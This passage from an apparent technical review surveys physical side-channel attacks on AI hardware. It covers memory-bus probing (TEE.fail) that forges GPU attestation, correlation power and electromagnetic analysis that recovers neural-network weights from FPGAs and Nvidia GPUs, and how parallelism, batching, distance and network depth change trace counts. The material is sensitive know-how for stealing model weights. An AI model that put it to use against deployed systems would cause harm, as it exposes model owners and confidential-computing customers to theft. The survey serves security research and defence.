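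The figures of 5,000 and 160,000 traces from GPU programs therefore don't estimate how many traces an attacker would need to recover an H100's session keys. The FPGA results are more relevant because they show that manufacturers have sold dedicated decryption hardware that leaked its key, but they don't show that current GPUs leak theirs.

### Probes on the memory bus

TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in 2025, recovers a key from a single use of it (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The attack reads encrypted data through a probe placed between a server's processor and its memory. One observation is enough because the probe records exact bits instead of measuring emissions, which leaves no noise to average away. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

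Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attackers used this to recover a key that signs attestation reports. To sign a message, the processor picks a secret random number $k$ and works through it a few bits at a time, using a precomputed table entry for each group of bits. The attackers listed the ciphertext of every entry and matched each value on the bus against the list.

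If the program handles four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal all 256 bits of $k$. The standard signature method, ECDSA, publishes two numbers, $r$ and $s$, with each signature, and anyone who also knows $k$ and the message's hash $h$ can calculate the private key $d$:

$$d = \frac{s \cdot k - h}{r} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is a public constant. One signature is therefore enough. Each match gives four bits, whereas a power reading at an SNR of 0.01 gives at most 0.0072, so one match is worth at least 550 such readings. A power attack on the same signature would also get only one trace of each $k$, because the processor picks a new one every time. It could still collect many signatures and target the step that multiplies $r$ by the private key, which stays the same.

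The key belonged to Intel's attestation system, but it was enough to undermine the GPU's protection too. Chuang and colleagues could present an unprotected processor as protected, and they passed Nvidia's attestation with a proof from a GPU in a different computer. They then ran workloads with no protection while the customer's checks still passed. An attacker who can do this doesn't need the GPU's own keys, because the customer sends the model or the prompts to the unprotected machine.

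Better memory encryption would stop the matching but not every leak on a bus. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack on neural-network accelerators that reverse-engineered encrypted models from memory access patterns alone. TEE.fail has demanding conditions, since the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, but a dishonest operator has both.

### What the manufacturers promise

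Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, who is also best placed to hold a probe next to the chip. Manufacturers nevertheless exclude much of what an operator could do from the protection they promise. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD describes physical attacks as out of scope for its protected virtual machines and plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also treats the attack as out of scope, and that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD's exclusion covers any physical attack, so it presumably applies to power and electromagnetic measurements too.

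Nvidia's position on emissions is less clear. The company offers confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and *Confidential AI Solutions* promotes it for shared and cloud environments. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may have physical access to the machine, intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU, and remove the GPU. Their model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory. Measuring emissions falls between the two, because it requires physical proximity but not necessarily opening the package.

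The known defences in Nvidia's confidential mode deal with side channels that software can read. According to ACM Queue, the H100 disables all its performance counters in this mode, and Asad and Grunseid found that the B200 also restricts precise timers and profiling tools. These measures help against another customer or a malicious program on the host, but not against a physical probe, which doesn't rely on the chip's counters, timers or profiling tools.

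Asad and Grunseid found that the protection slows well-configured language models by only about 1% to 3%, which makes it attractive to use without checking what it covers. They assumed it was secure and tested only its effect on speed.

Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues describe schemes that accept only machines in recognised data centres, or only specific processors known to be in secure locations. These checks would also make emissions harder to measure, but customers would again have to trust the data centre's operators.

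## Recovering single model weights from partial sums

Encrypting a stored model doesn't hide its weights from someone who measures the chip while it runs, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before multiplying with them. Most attacks on weights in accelerators target the partial sum, the running total that the chip updates after every multiplication.

### Why attackers target the running total

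Correlation power analysis requires a value that changes between runs. The chip loads the same weight every time, so the weight itself is a poor target. The finished sum changes with the input, but it depends on all the weights at once, and a filter with nine 8-bit weights has about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ possible combinations. The partial sum also changes with the input, and an attacker who knows the previous partial sum has only one unknown weight to recover at each step.

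Suppose the register holds 12 (01100 in binary) and the next input is 3. If the weight is 5, the new total is 12 + 15 = 27 (11011), and four bits flip. If the weight is 4, the new total is 24 (11000), and two bits flip. The chip should therefore draw slightly more power if the weight is 5.

One trace can't identify the weight, because the difference in power is tiny compared with the noise and many of the 256 possible weights predict the same number of flips. In another run, the register might hold 9 (01001) when the input is 3. A weight of 5 would then give 24 (11000) and flip two bits, while a weight of 4 would give 21 (10101) and flip three. If the weight is 5, the first run should draw more power than the second, and if it is 4, slightly less. Over many runs with random inputs, the predictions from the right guess correlate best with the measurements.

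The first step of every sum is harder to attack because the register starts at zero and then receives only a single product. *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the weights 11, 22, 44 and 88. Multiplied by an input of 5, they give 55, 110, 220 and 440, which all have five 1 bits because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place left. The four guesses give identical predictions for every positive input, so only negative inputs help to tell them apart.

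A non-zero total in the register removes this ambiguity. If the register holds 9, a weight of 11 changes it to 64 and flips three bits, while a weight of 22 changes it to 119 and flips six. In simulations by Yoshida and colleagues, the correct guess barely stood out when the register started at zero, but stood out clearly when it already held an earlier product.

### How each recovered weight helps to find the next

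Once the attacker has settled on 5 for the first weight in the example, they know that the register holds 27 and can predict the next step. If the next input is 2 and the guess for the next weight is 3, the total changes from 27 to 33, which flips four bits. An attacker who had wrongly settled on 4 would start from 24 and predict a change to 30, which flips only two. One wrong weight therefore spoils the predictions for all later weights in the same sum.

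Attackers can correct a wrong guess for one weight by testing it together with later weights. Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, attacked a column of three multiply-and-add cells with 8-bit weights. When they tested the first weight alone, the correct value ranked about 50th, even with 100,000 traces. They therefore kept the 50 best guesses for the first weight, found the best second weight for each, then the best third weight for each pair, and chose the combination with the highest correlation. This takes about 26,000 tests, compared with 16.8 million for all possible combinations, and every test uses the same traces.

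The method recovered all three weights from 20,000 traces. The right combination had a correlation of 0.063, which by Mangard's estimate requires about 7,000 traces. In the experiment, however, 10,000 traces were not enough, probably because some wrong combinations resemble the right one.

The same chain can continue from one layer to the next, because an attacker who has all the weights of a layer can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs of the following layer. Jap, Breier and colleagues simulated such an attack on a network with 8-bit weights in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024). Once they knew all the weights, they also recovered the bias, a constant that the chip adds to each sum, by targeting that addition. Simulated leakage can't show whether the chain would continue through all the layers of a network on a real chip.

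### From microcontrollers to a commercial accelerator

The early attacks targeted much simpler chips than GPUs. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recovered weights from two microcontrollers, which carry out one multiplication at a time. They targeted the product of the input and the weight instead of the running total. The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, but they assumed that each was between −5 and 5 and accepted an error of 0.01, which left at most 1,000 candidates per weight.

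Recovering one weight took about 1,000 traces on the simpler chip and about twice as many on the faster one. The recovered weights were not always exact, and in one case the attack found 0.890625 instead of 0.89. Even so, Batina and colleagues' copy of a network for handwritten digits was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original. For a network with 8-bit weights, the attack could identify the correct value after about 50,000 traces when the chip stored the full product, or 10,000 when it first shortened the product to 8 bits. For larger networks, the researchers averaged ten runs into each trace.

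Later attacks on FPGAs targeted several multiply-and-add cells working at once. Yoshida and colleagues built two kinds of 3 × 3 grid, one arranged like the grid in a TPU. They recovered all nine weights from the other grid, but on the TPU-like grid they identified six and narrowed the remaining three to two possibilities. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) reports that this took 100,000 traces. It also describes an attack by Dubey and colleagues that needed 45,000 traces even though each weight in that network was a single bit.

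Li and colleagues also attacked a 3 × 3 grid, but 460,000 traces revealed the weights of only one of its three columns. Simulated traces without noise gave the same result, so recording more traces would not have solved the problem. In this design, each input moves across the columns from cell to cell, so registers in neighbouring columns can change at the same moment in response to the same input. The numbers of flipped bits in one pair of cells had a correlation of 0.29. Random noise averages out over many traces, but this interference doesn't, because it depends on the same inputs as the attacker's predictions.

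The attack succeeded on the last column because the inputs stop there. Li and colleagues then loaded the recovered weights into an identical device, set all its other weights to zero and recorded it processing the same inputs. Subtracting these recordings from the victim's traces removed the last column's signal and exposed the next column. 40,000 traces from the victim were enough to recover all nine weights. The attacker also needs two recordings from the identical device for each victim trace, for a total of 120,000 recordings.

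These FPGA designs were small, and the one that Li and colleagues built ran at only 1.5 MHz. In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration* (2024), Gongye, Luo and colleagues attacked a commercial accelerator that had an encrypted design and ran at 320 MHz. The survey by Horváth and colleagues credits them with recovering 8-bit weights, the network's layers and the accelerator's architecture despite the encryption.

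### BarraCUDA: weights from two Nvidia GPUs

Before BarraCUDA, which Horvath and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025, physical attacks on GPUs had recovered the architecture of neural networks but not their weights. BarraCUDA used electromagnetic traces from a Jetson Nano, which has 128 GPU cores, and a newer Jetson Orin Nano, which has 1,024.

The attacker has to know the order in which the program adds the products, because each prediction starts from the previous total. Nvidia's TensorRT software, whose source code is not public, generates the program, so Horvath and colleagues translated the finished program back into readable instructions. They then used a profiling device to find when each weight leaks, by comparing traces in which the weight stayed the same with traces in which it changed randomly. Profiling a filter with nine weights this way would take about 270,000 traces,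 which is few compared with the number needed for the attack itself.

The network was EfficientNet-B0, a widely used network for recognising images.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Guesses per weight | About 35,000 | 256 |
| Traces needed | At most 20 million | 300,000 on average, at most 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
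| Time to align the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers attacked | First two convolutional layers | First convolutional layer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

Some parameters on the Jetson Nano took far fewer than 20 million traces, including one bias that needed about 5 million. The newer GPU in the Orin Nano has eight times as many cores but needed fewer traces, so a larger chip is not automatically safer. The reason is unclear because the two experiments also used different number formats and measured at different places. Processing 16 images at a time instead of one required only moderately more traces on the Orin Nano. Kraken, a later attack led by Horvath, needed fewer traces.

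The results depend on the attackers having physical access and knowing the network's architecture and inputs. Attacking 8-bit weights generally also requires choosing the inputs.

The weights were random, not trained. The researchers confirmed that most weights in large trained networks, including EfficientNet-B0, lie between −5 and 5, the range they searched. But trained weights tend to be close to zero, and a tiny weight barely changes the running total. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can erase the change, so the attacker learns only that the weight is small. Attacking a trained network could therefore take more traces, although errors in such small weights would also matter less to an attacker who only wants a working copy.

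### Why 8-bit weights need chosen inputs

The GPU's instruction for 16-bit numbers performs two multiplications at once, but it adds each product to its own half of a 32-bit register. Each half is therefore a running total that changes by one product at a time, so the attacker tests one weight at a time. If the weight lies between −5 and 5, there are only about 35,000 candidates among the 65,536 possible 16-bit values.

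The instruction for 8-bit integers adds four products to a single total. Suppose the register holds 12, the next four weights are 5, 4, 7 and 2, and the inputs are 3, 1, 6 and 2. The products are 15, 4, 42 and 4, so the register changes from 12 to 77 and never holds 27, the sum after the first product. The attacker can't test whether the first weight is 5 without also guessing the other three, which raises the number of guesses from $2^8$, or 256, to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion.

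If the attacker sets the last three inputs to zero, their products are zero whatever the weights are. The register then changes from 12 to 27, as in the first example, and the attacker has only 256 guesses to test. To find the other three weights, the attacker repeats the attack, leaving a different input non-zero each time.

Whether an attack needs chosen inputs depends on the layer. The convolutional layer on the Orin Nano had only one input channel, so each partial sum depended on just one new weight. With a three-channel colour image, it would depend on three unknown weights, which would require 16.8 million guesses. Horvath and colleagues tested chosen inputs on a separate network with one fully connected layer, which had 784 inputs and 512 nodes. Recovering a weight again took about 300,000 traces on average.

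Attackers can set the inputs of the first layer directly, but not those of deeper layers. For deeper layers, Horvath and colleagues suggest recording runs with random inputs and keeping only the traces in which the right values are zero. Zeros are common inside networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If half of the values were zero, independently of one another, one trace in 16 would have zeros in three given positions and a nonzero value in the fourth. Collecting 300,000 usable traces would then take 4.8 million recordings, but the same recordings would serve all four positions.

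The alternative is to calculate which network inputs would produce zeros in the deeper layer, similar to what Gongye and colleagues did. This would take far fewer traces, but Horvath and colleagues tested neither method and recovered no 8-bit weights beyond the first layer.

### Traces and guesses are separate costs

The number of traces an attack needs depends largely on noise, and the computing needed to analyse them depends on the number of guesses. By Mangard's formula, a 1% total risk of error requires a $z$ of about 3.9 for the 256 guesses needed for one weight and 6.9 for the 4.3 billion needed for four. Guessing four weights at once would therefore take about three times as many traces and 16.8 million times as many guesses as guessing one. The true increase in traces is probably larger, because many combinations produce similar totals.

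Computing time would be a much greater obstacle. At the rate BarraCUDA achieved for 16-bit weights, testing 4.3 billion guesses for each group of four weights would take about a week on 300,000 traces and 11 weeks on 3 million. With zeroed inputs, recovering the same four weights takes about 20 minutes.

Analysis took five minutes for an 8-bit weight with 256 guesses, almost as long as for a 16-bit weight with 35,000. When there are this few guesses, most of the time probably goes into reading and processing the traces, so a weight format with fewer possible values doesn't make the analysis much faster.

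An attacker could collect the fully connected layer's four sets of 300,000 traces in less than a day, but at five minutes per weight, one machine would need almost four years to recover all 401,408 weights from them.

An owner can also force an attacker to make more guesses without changing how much the chip leaks. Horvath and colleagues suggest starting each running total from the filter's bias instead of zero. In a network with 16-bit numbers, the attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which they estimate at $2^{32}$ combinations. This protects only the start of each sum, because an attacker who finds the right pair knows the running total again and can test each later weight in the filter with about 35,000 guesses, as before. The method also doesn't work for the 8-bit networks they attacked, which store the bias as a 32-bit floating-point number that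 can't be the starting value of an integer total.

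## How parallel processing and distance change the trace count

An accelerator computes thousands of products at once, and an attacker usually wants to isolate one of them. Every other unit working at that moment adds to the measured signal, but whether this protects a large chip depends on which data the units share. Units that share no data only add noise, which the attacker can remove with more traces. Sharing an input can make an attack fail however many traces the attacker has, while sharing a weight makes the attack easier.

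### Units that share nothing

Suppose $n$ units each overwrite a register at the same moment. Each contributes a variance $v$ to the power, and the rest of the chip and the measuring equipment contribute a variance $V$. If the attacker predicts the power of one unit, the other $n-1$ count as noise:

$$SNR = \frac{v}{(n-1)\,v + V}$$

For a weak signal, Mangard's estimate of $28/SNR$ traces becomes

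$$N \approx 28\left(n - 1 + \frac{V}{v}\right)$$

so each additional unit costs the attacker about 28 more traces. If the other units were the only source of noise, an attack would need about 420 traces for 16 units, 7,100 for 256 units, and 1.8 million for the 65,536 units in the first TPU's grid. The protection grows only in proportion to the size of the chip, and 1.8 million traces is not many. The BarraCUDA attackers collected up to 20 million in ten days.

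On a GPU, the rest of the chip and the measurement can add far more noise than the neighbouring units. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements of the Jetson Nano by adding noise to a simulation until it recovered about as many weight bits as the real attack. The best match was a standard deviation of about 850, on a scale where one flipped bit adds 1. The Hamming distance between two random 16-bit values has a variance of 4, so $V/v$ is about 180,000. The Jetson Nano has 128 cores, which can update about 256 such values at once. Together these updates would cause less than 0.2% of the noise variance, so a chip with twice as many cores but otherwise the same noise would be almost as easy to attack.

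### Units that share an input

The formula assumes that the units process unrelated data. But in a fully connected layer, every node multiplies the same inputs by its own weights, so a chip that computes several nodes at once sends the same input to several units. Brosch and colleagues studied a design in which every unit receives the same 8-bit input, multiplies it by its own 8-bit weight and adds the product to its own 32-bit register.

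The experiment consisted of 10,000 simulations for each number of units, with random weights and inputs and no random noise. With more than 16 units, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of one unit, meaning the variance of its power divided by the variance of the other units' combined power, was close to zero.

A low SNR would not stop the attack by itself. At the noise level that Qaiss and colleagues estimated, the SNR in BarraCUDA was about 0.0000055, and that attack succeeded. The obstacle is that the signals of units with the same input rise and fall partly together. If every pair of units had the same correlation $p$, the correlation between one unit's power and the total power of all $n$ would be

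$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,p}{n}}$$

With $p = 0$, this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks towards zero as units are added. With a positive $p$, it levels off at $\sqrt{p}$.

Real pairs of units differ in how strongly they correlate, so Brosch and colleagues fitted a curve to their simulations instead:

$$\rho(n) = a\,e^{-bn} + c$$

Here $\rho(n)$ is the correlation that the correct guess reaches with $n$ units, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on which multiplication the attacker targets. For the first multiplication, $a = 0.369$, $b = 0.637$ and $c = 0.534$. For the eighth, $a = 0.482$, $b = 0.507$ and $c = 0.393$. The curve is unreliable for very few units, giving 0.68 for a single unit, where the simulated correlation is exactly 1.

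| Units working at once | Correlation of the correct guess, unrelated inputs | Correlation of the correct guess, shared input (eighth multiplication) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The shared input is the more likely cause of the lower limit. Brosch and colleagues attribute the limit to the width of the register, which restricts the possible power values, but units with the same registers and unrelated inputs would have no such limit.

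From eight units on, the correct guess correlates better when the units share an input, but wrong guesses also correlate well. Suppose two units with weights 11 and 13 receive the same input, and the power is the sum of the Hamming weights of their products.

| Input | Weight 11 | Weight 13 | Total power | Prediction for the wrong guess 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
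| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The total's correlation is 0.61 with the predictions for 11 and 0.49 with those for 13, but 0.81 with those for 9, which neither unit uses. Recording each input a million times would give the same seven totals, so the attacker would still confidently choose 9.

Two units are enough to mislead the attacker here only because there are so few inputs (seven). In the simulations, wrong guesses overtook the correct one at about 10 units for the first multiplication and about 15 for later ones. Later multiplications are better targets because the running totals of different units have diverged more by then. But to attack one, the attacker must already know the earlier weights or guess them all together. The eighth multiplication depends on eight weights, which have $2^{64}$ possible combinations.

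### A test on an FPGA

Brosch and colleagues then built the design on an FPGA and recorded 100,000 power traces for each number of units. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover its first two weights together. The attack couldn't recover the first weight alone because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which affected the power more than the register did. With eight or more units, a wrong guess always ranked first, even when the researchers targeted the eighth multiplication and assumed the attacker knew the seven earlier weights. The results were similar with weights from a network trained to recognize handwritten digits.

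The researchers attribute the gap between 15 units in theory and eight in practice to noise missing from their simulations. Random noise is probably not the main reason, because with 100,000 traces it shifts a correlation by only about 0.003. Even with a single unit, the best wrong guess had a correlation of 0.77, against 0.79 for the correct one, while in the simulations the best wrong guess reached only about 0.2. Other activity that depends on the inputs, such as loading them, would raise the correlations of wrong guesses. This effect doesn't average out, so more traces probably wouldn't have made the attack work.

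The paper also gives its limit as an SNR, but the value is 0.045 in one place and about 0.02 in others. Both values apply only where the noise comes from units with the same input. They are not minimums for accelerators in general, since the SNR in BarraCUDA is much lower.

Brosch and colleagues conclude that designs with more than 15 parallel units don't need masking against attacks that measure the power of the whole chip. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only attackers who predict one unit at a time. In the 3 × 3 grid that Li and colleagues attacked, each column needed at most 30,000 traces when the other columns had zero weights. They overcame the interference between columns by subtracting recordings of the columns they had already recovered, made on an identical device. However, their grid had an easy column to start with, which the design of Brosch and colleagues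 lacks.

Many accelerators fall between the two cases. Brosch and colleagues mention a published design with an 8 × 8 grid, in which each unit shares its input with seven others while the remaining 56 process different data. More traces can remove the noise from those 56 units, but not the interference from the seven that share the target's input. Nobody has yet worked out how such mixtures behave. The results also don't transfer directly to grids like the TPU's, where inputs reach the columns at different times.

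### Interference as a deliberate defence

Cryptographers have tried to exploit the same effect. In *Towards Super-Exponential Side-Channel Security with Efficient Leakage-Resilient PRFs*, Medwed, Standaert and Joux argued that a cipher's resistance can grow with its degree of parallelism. They proposed giving many S-boxes the same input at once so that an attacker can't separate the key bytes.

Unterstein, Heyszl and colleagues (2017), in *Dissecting Leakage Resilient PRFs with Multivariate Localized EM Attacks*, tested a cipher design of this type on an FPGA. The defence assumes that all the S-boxes leak in the same way, but on the chip they leaked differently because small differences in their placement changed the timing of their signals. A template attack using electromagnetic measurements taken close to the chip could tell the S-boxes apart.

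Accelerators have the same weakness, because a probe near the chip picks up some units more strongly than others. Brosch and colleagues estimate that a probe would have to isolate four or fewer units to recover weights from their FPGA. The protection they report therefore holds against someone who measures the chip's total power, but much less against someone who can open the device.

### Threads that share a weight

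Matrix multiplication also applies each weight to many inputs, and a GPU does much of this work in parallel. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict all these results from a single guess of the weight, so part of what would otherwise be noise becomes signal.

Suppose $m$ registers depend on the same weight and different inputs, and each contributes variance $v$. The signal variance is $v$ if the attacker predicts only one register and $mv$ if the attacker predicts their sum. When most of the noise comes from other sources, predicting the sum makes the SNR $m$ times as high, so the attack needs only about $1/m$ as many traces.

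In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used this idea against tensor cores, the circuits in Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. The instruction they attacked multiplies 16 rows of inputs by eight columns of weights, each from a different filter, and writes 128 sums to registers. Each weight affects 16 of those sums, so the attack predicts their combined power:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} HD(s_i, s_i')$$

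Here $s_i$ is the old content of a register, $s_i'$ is the new content, and $HD$ is the Hamming distance. The attack treats the other 112 registers as noise.

Those 112 registers process the same inputs with seven other weights, so the interference that Brosch and colleagues described is also present. Eight weights per input is below the simulated limit of 10 to 15 units, but the attack on the FPGA began to fail at eight. The interference didn't prevent the attack on the GPU, perhaps because a probe near the chip doesn't pick up all the registers equally.

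The attackers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. They recovered one 8-bit weight at a time by setting three of every four inputs to zero, as in the 8-bit BarraCUDA attack. Every active multiprocessor on the GPU leaked some of the weights, but not necessarily all.

### How much the summed prediction gained

*Kraken* gives two averages for this attack in consecutive sentences, 300,000 traces and 100,000. The first may be BarraCUDA's average, since Horvath and colleagues reported an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights. If so, the new method reduced the count to a third. If 300,000 is the new attack's own average, the new method did not reduce the count.

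The paper contrasts its result with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA required, but that figure is for BarraCUDA's 16-bit attack and its hardest 8-bit weights. BarraCUDA's 8-bit average is a fairer comparison because the new attack also targeted 8-bit weights.

| Attack | Weight format | Traces per weight |
|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | 16-bit | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
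| Kraken, summed prediction | 8-bit | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Kraken, three moments combined | 8-bit | About 10,000 for one weight |

Even a threefold reduction is much less than the factor of 16 in the calculation above. But the two experiments used different GPUs, and the one in *Kraken* ran at a much higher clock speed, which makes measurement harder. Only a comparison of both methods on the same traces would show how much the summed prediction contributes.

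### Combining several moments of one trace

A filter slides across the whole image, so the chip uses each weight many times during a single run. *Kraken* therefore also combines several moments of the same trace. For two moments $x$ and $y$, the attack adds the two predictions and correlates the result with

$$t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2$$

where $t_x$ and $t_y$ are the measured values. The researchers chose the square because it worked best in their experiments, not because a theory predicted it. They call the method a higher-order attack. The term normally refers to attacks that combine the separate parts of a masked secret, but the GPU had no masking, and the purpose here is only to collect more signal.

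With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first among the candidates after just over 10,000 traces. The paper gives no average across weights for the combined method.

The gain is also larger than combining the moments should produce. Three moments with equal signals and independent noise contain three times as much information as one, which would reduce 100,000 traces to about 33,000 at best. Adding them together would achieve less, because the noise adds up as fast as the signal. So the weight shown may leak more than the average weight, or some of the moments may be unusually informative. The low count for this weight is therefore not a reliable estimate for the other 287.

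All these gains depend on the attacker knowing the inputs the chip processes in parallel. An attacker who owns the device can supply those inputs. On a shared server that combines requests from several customers, an attacker knows only their own request, and the others remain noise.

### Larger batches

A GPU often processes several inputs together in a batch. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues tested how batch size affects an attack on 8-bit weights on the Jetson Orin Nano. The first layer needed 512 threads for one image and 7,232 for a batch of 16, about 14 times as many. The number of traces the attack needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000.

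The GPU has eight multiprocessors, each of which can start four warps of 32 threads per clock cycle, so at most 1,024 threads can start an instruction together. The remaining threads wait, which makes the trace longer but not noisier at any given moment. Going from 512 threads to 1,024 could at most double the noise, which fits the measured increase of about 67%. If all the threads had run at once and caused most of the noise, the attack would have needed about 4 million traces.

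With a larger batch, recording and aligning the traces took five days instead of two. But each trace also contained many more sums that depended on the same weight, and the BarraCUDA attack didn't use those sums. Horvath and colleagues suggested that a later attack could use them, and combining moments as in *Kraken* is one way to do so. Larger batches might therefore help an attacker who knows all the images.

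On a GPU with many more multiprocessors, a larger batch could keep more of them busy at once and add more noise than it did on the Orin Nano. An attacker could respond by measuring each multiprocessor separately. Horvath and colleagues expect this to make attacks on data-centre GPUs require more resources, but they didn't test such a GPU.

### Measuring from a distance

A signal gets weaker with distance, while the noise from the antenna and other radio sources doesn't. In the far field, a radio wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so the variance that a secret causes falls with the square of the distance. If the noise stays the same, doubling the distance quadruples the number of traces an attack needs, and moving from 25 cm to one metre multiplies it by 16.

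In the far-field part of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues put an antenna one metre from an Nvidia RTX 4090 desktop GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They targeted one 16-bit weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer, and each weight had 5,106 possible values. They averaged 500 runs for each of 4,000 different inputs, or 2 million runs in total.

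The correct value ranked 0 in one matrix, 4 in another and 11 in the third, so the attack fully recovered only one of the three weights. The other two ranks are still evidence of leakage, because a random ranking would put the correct value in the first 12 places only about once in 425 attempts. But the paper presents the three weights as examples, so they may be among its better results.

Half as many runs gave better results at 25 cm without the glass. This is consistent with a signal that weakens with distance, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from distance, because the researchers changed the distance and the glass together.

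The GPU adds eight products before it writes the sum to a register, and the researchers also assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. A real attacker wouldn't know them and would have to guess all eight together, which gives $2^{128}$ combinations.

Horvath and colleagues describe a way around this. If the seven other inputs stay the same in every run, their products add up to one unknown constant, which the attacker can guess together with the target weight. There are about 18 trillion combinations to try, which takes about five hours per weight at a billion per second. But an attacker who only chooses the text can't hold seven of a language model's input values constant while varying the eighth. The researchers say that exploiting the far-field leak isn't yet practical.

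Two of the leakage tests may have produced a stronger signal than ordinary use would, because the researchers filled the batch with 32 or 128 copies of the same input. As with identical blocks in the AES attacks, 32 copies produce 32 times as much signal variance as 32 different inputs. A service that answers different customers at once wouldn't normally process such batches.

ModelSpy can recover model architectures from up to six metres away, but this does not indicate how far away an attack on weights would work. If the number of runs grows with the square of the distance, recovering one weight at six metres would take about 72 million runs, and the attacker would still need to know the seven weights next to it.

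## From single weights to a whole model

BarraCUDA recovered 9,564 parameters from a network that has millions. Recovering the rest may take no additional traces, because an attacker can analyse the same set of traces again for every weight. If weights in deep layers are as easy to recover as those near the input, only the computing time grows with the model's size.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking more layers won't require more traces, because the attack assumes nothing about a layer's inputs. If so, 20 million traces would be enough for the entire network, and the remaining obstacle would be computing power. But they attacked only the first two layers of a network with random weights. According to Qaiss and colleagues, Horvath's team also calculated each prediction from the true values of the earlier weights, so a mistake in one weight couldn't affect the next.

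Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the BarraCUDA researchers, tested the argument in November 2026. They could reuse one set of simulated traces for every weight, but deeper layers needed far more traces than the first. The number of traces needed to recover one weight is therefore a poor predictor of the number needed to recover the whole model.

### An attacker with perfect measurements

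The simulated attacker knows the network's architecture and sees the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum without noise. The attacker uses correlation power analysis to recover the weights one at a time, layer by layer, and calculates every prediction from the weights already recovered. The main target was a trained eight-layer network with about 550,000 weights that uses 16-bit floating-point numbers. It sorts small photos into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy.

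Fewer than ten traces were enough to recover an AES key under these conditions, but 150,000 weren't enough to recover all the network's weights exactly. The first layer's weights were easy to recover, and the error rate in the last layer also fell quickly as the number of traces rose. It fell much more slowly in the second, fourth and seventh layers, so a layer's depth isn't the only thing that affects how hard its weights are to recover.

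The measurements here contain no noise to average away, so a wrong guess can be chosen only if its predictions fit every trace as well as the right guess's do. More traces help only if they include an input for which the two guesses make different predictions.

### Why deep layers give the attacker less to work with

An image classifier has to discard most of the differences between photos, so two photos of cats produce very different values in the first layer but more similar values in later layers. ReLU also sets many values to zero. If the input to a weight is zero in every trace, the weight never affects the partial sum, and no number of such traces will reveal it.

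Qaiss and colleagues found that random weights make this problem worse. They attacked two untrained versions of the network with 10,000 traces each. One had weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, and its computed values soon became too large for the 16-bit format. The other had the small starting weights that the PyTorch software uses by default, and its values shrank towards zero. In both, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, whereas the same attack got much further into the trained network. An experiment on random weights therefore can't show how hard the deep layers of a real network are to attack.

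Photo inputs gave lower error rates than random pixels in almost every layer, and the gap was largest in deep layers. Photos that the network nearly always misclassified led to more errors in the deep layers than photos it recognised. BarraCUDA used random inputs, so its attack would probably benefit from realistic ones.

An attacker can also choose which part of the photo to analyse. A filter uses the same weight at many positions, so the attacker can calculate which position has the most distinct input values and analyse that one. For VGG-11, a widely used image-recognition network with 11 layers, analysing the same position for every weight failed with 40,000 traces, but choosing the best position produced a copy as accurate as the original.

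### How rounding hides the exact weight

A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant decimal digits. Suppose a chip keeps exactly three, the input is 1 and the weight is either 1.23 or 1.24. If the running total is 4.52, the new total is 5.75 or 5.76, and an attacker can tell the two weights apart. If the running total is 45.2, the exact results are 46.43 and 46.44, but the chip rounds both to 46.4. The register holds the same bits in both cases, so even a perfect measurement can't separate the two weights at this step.

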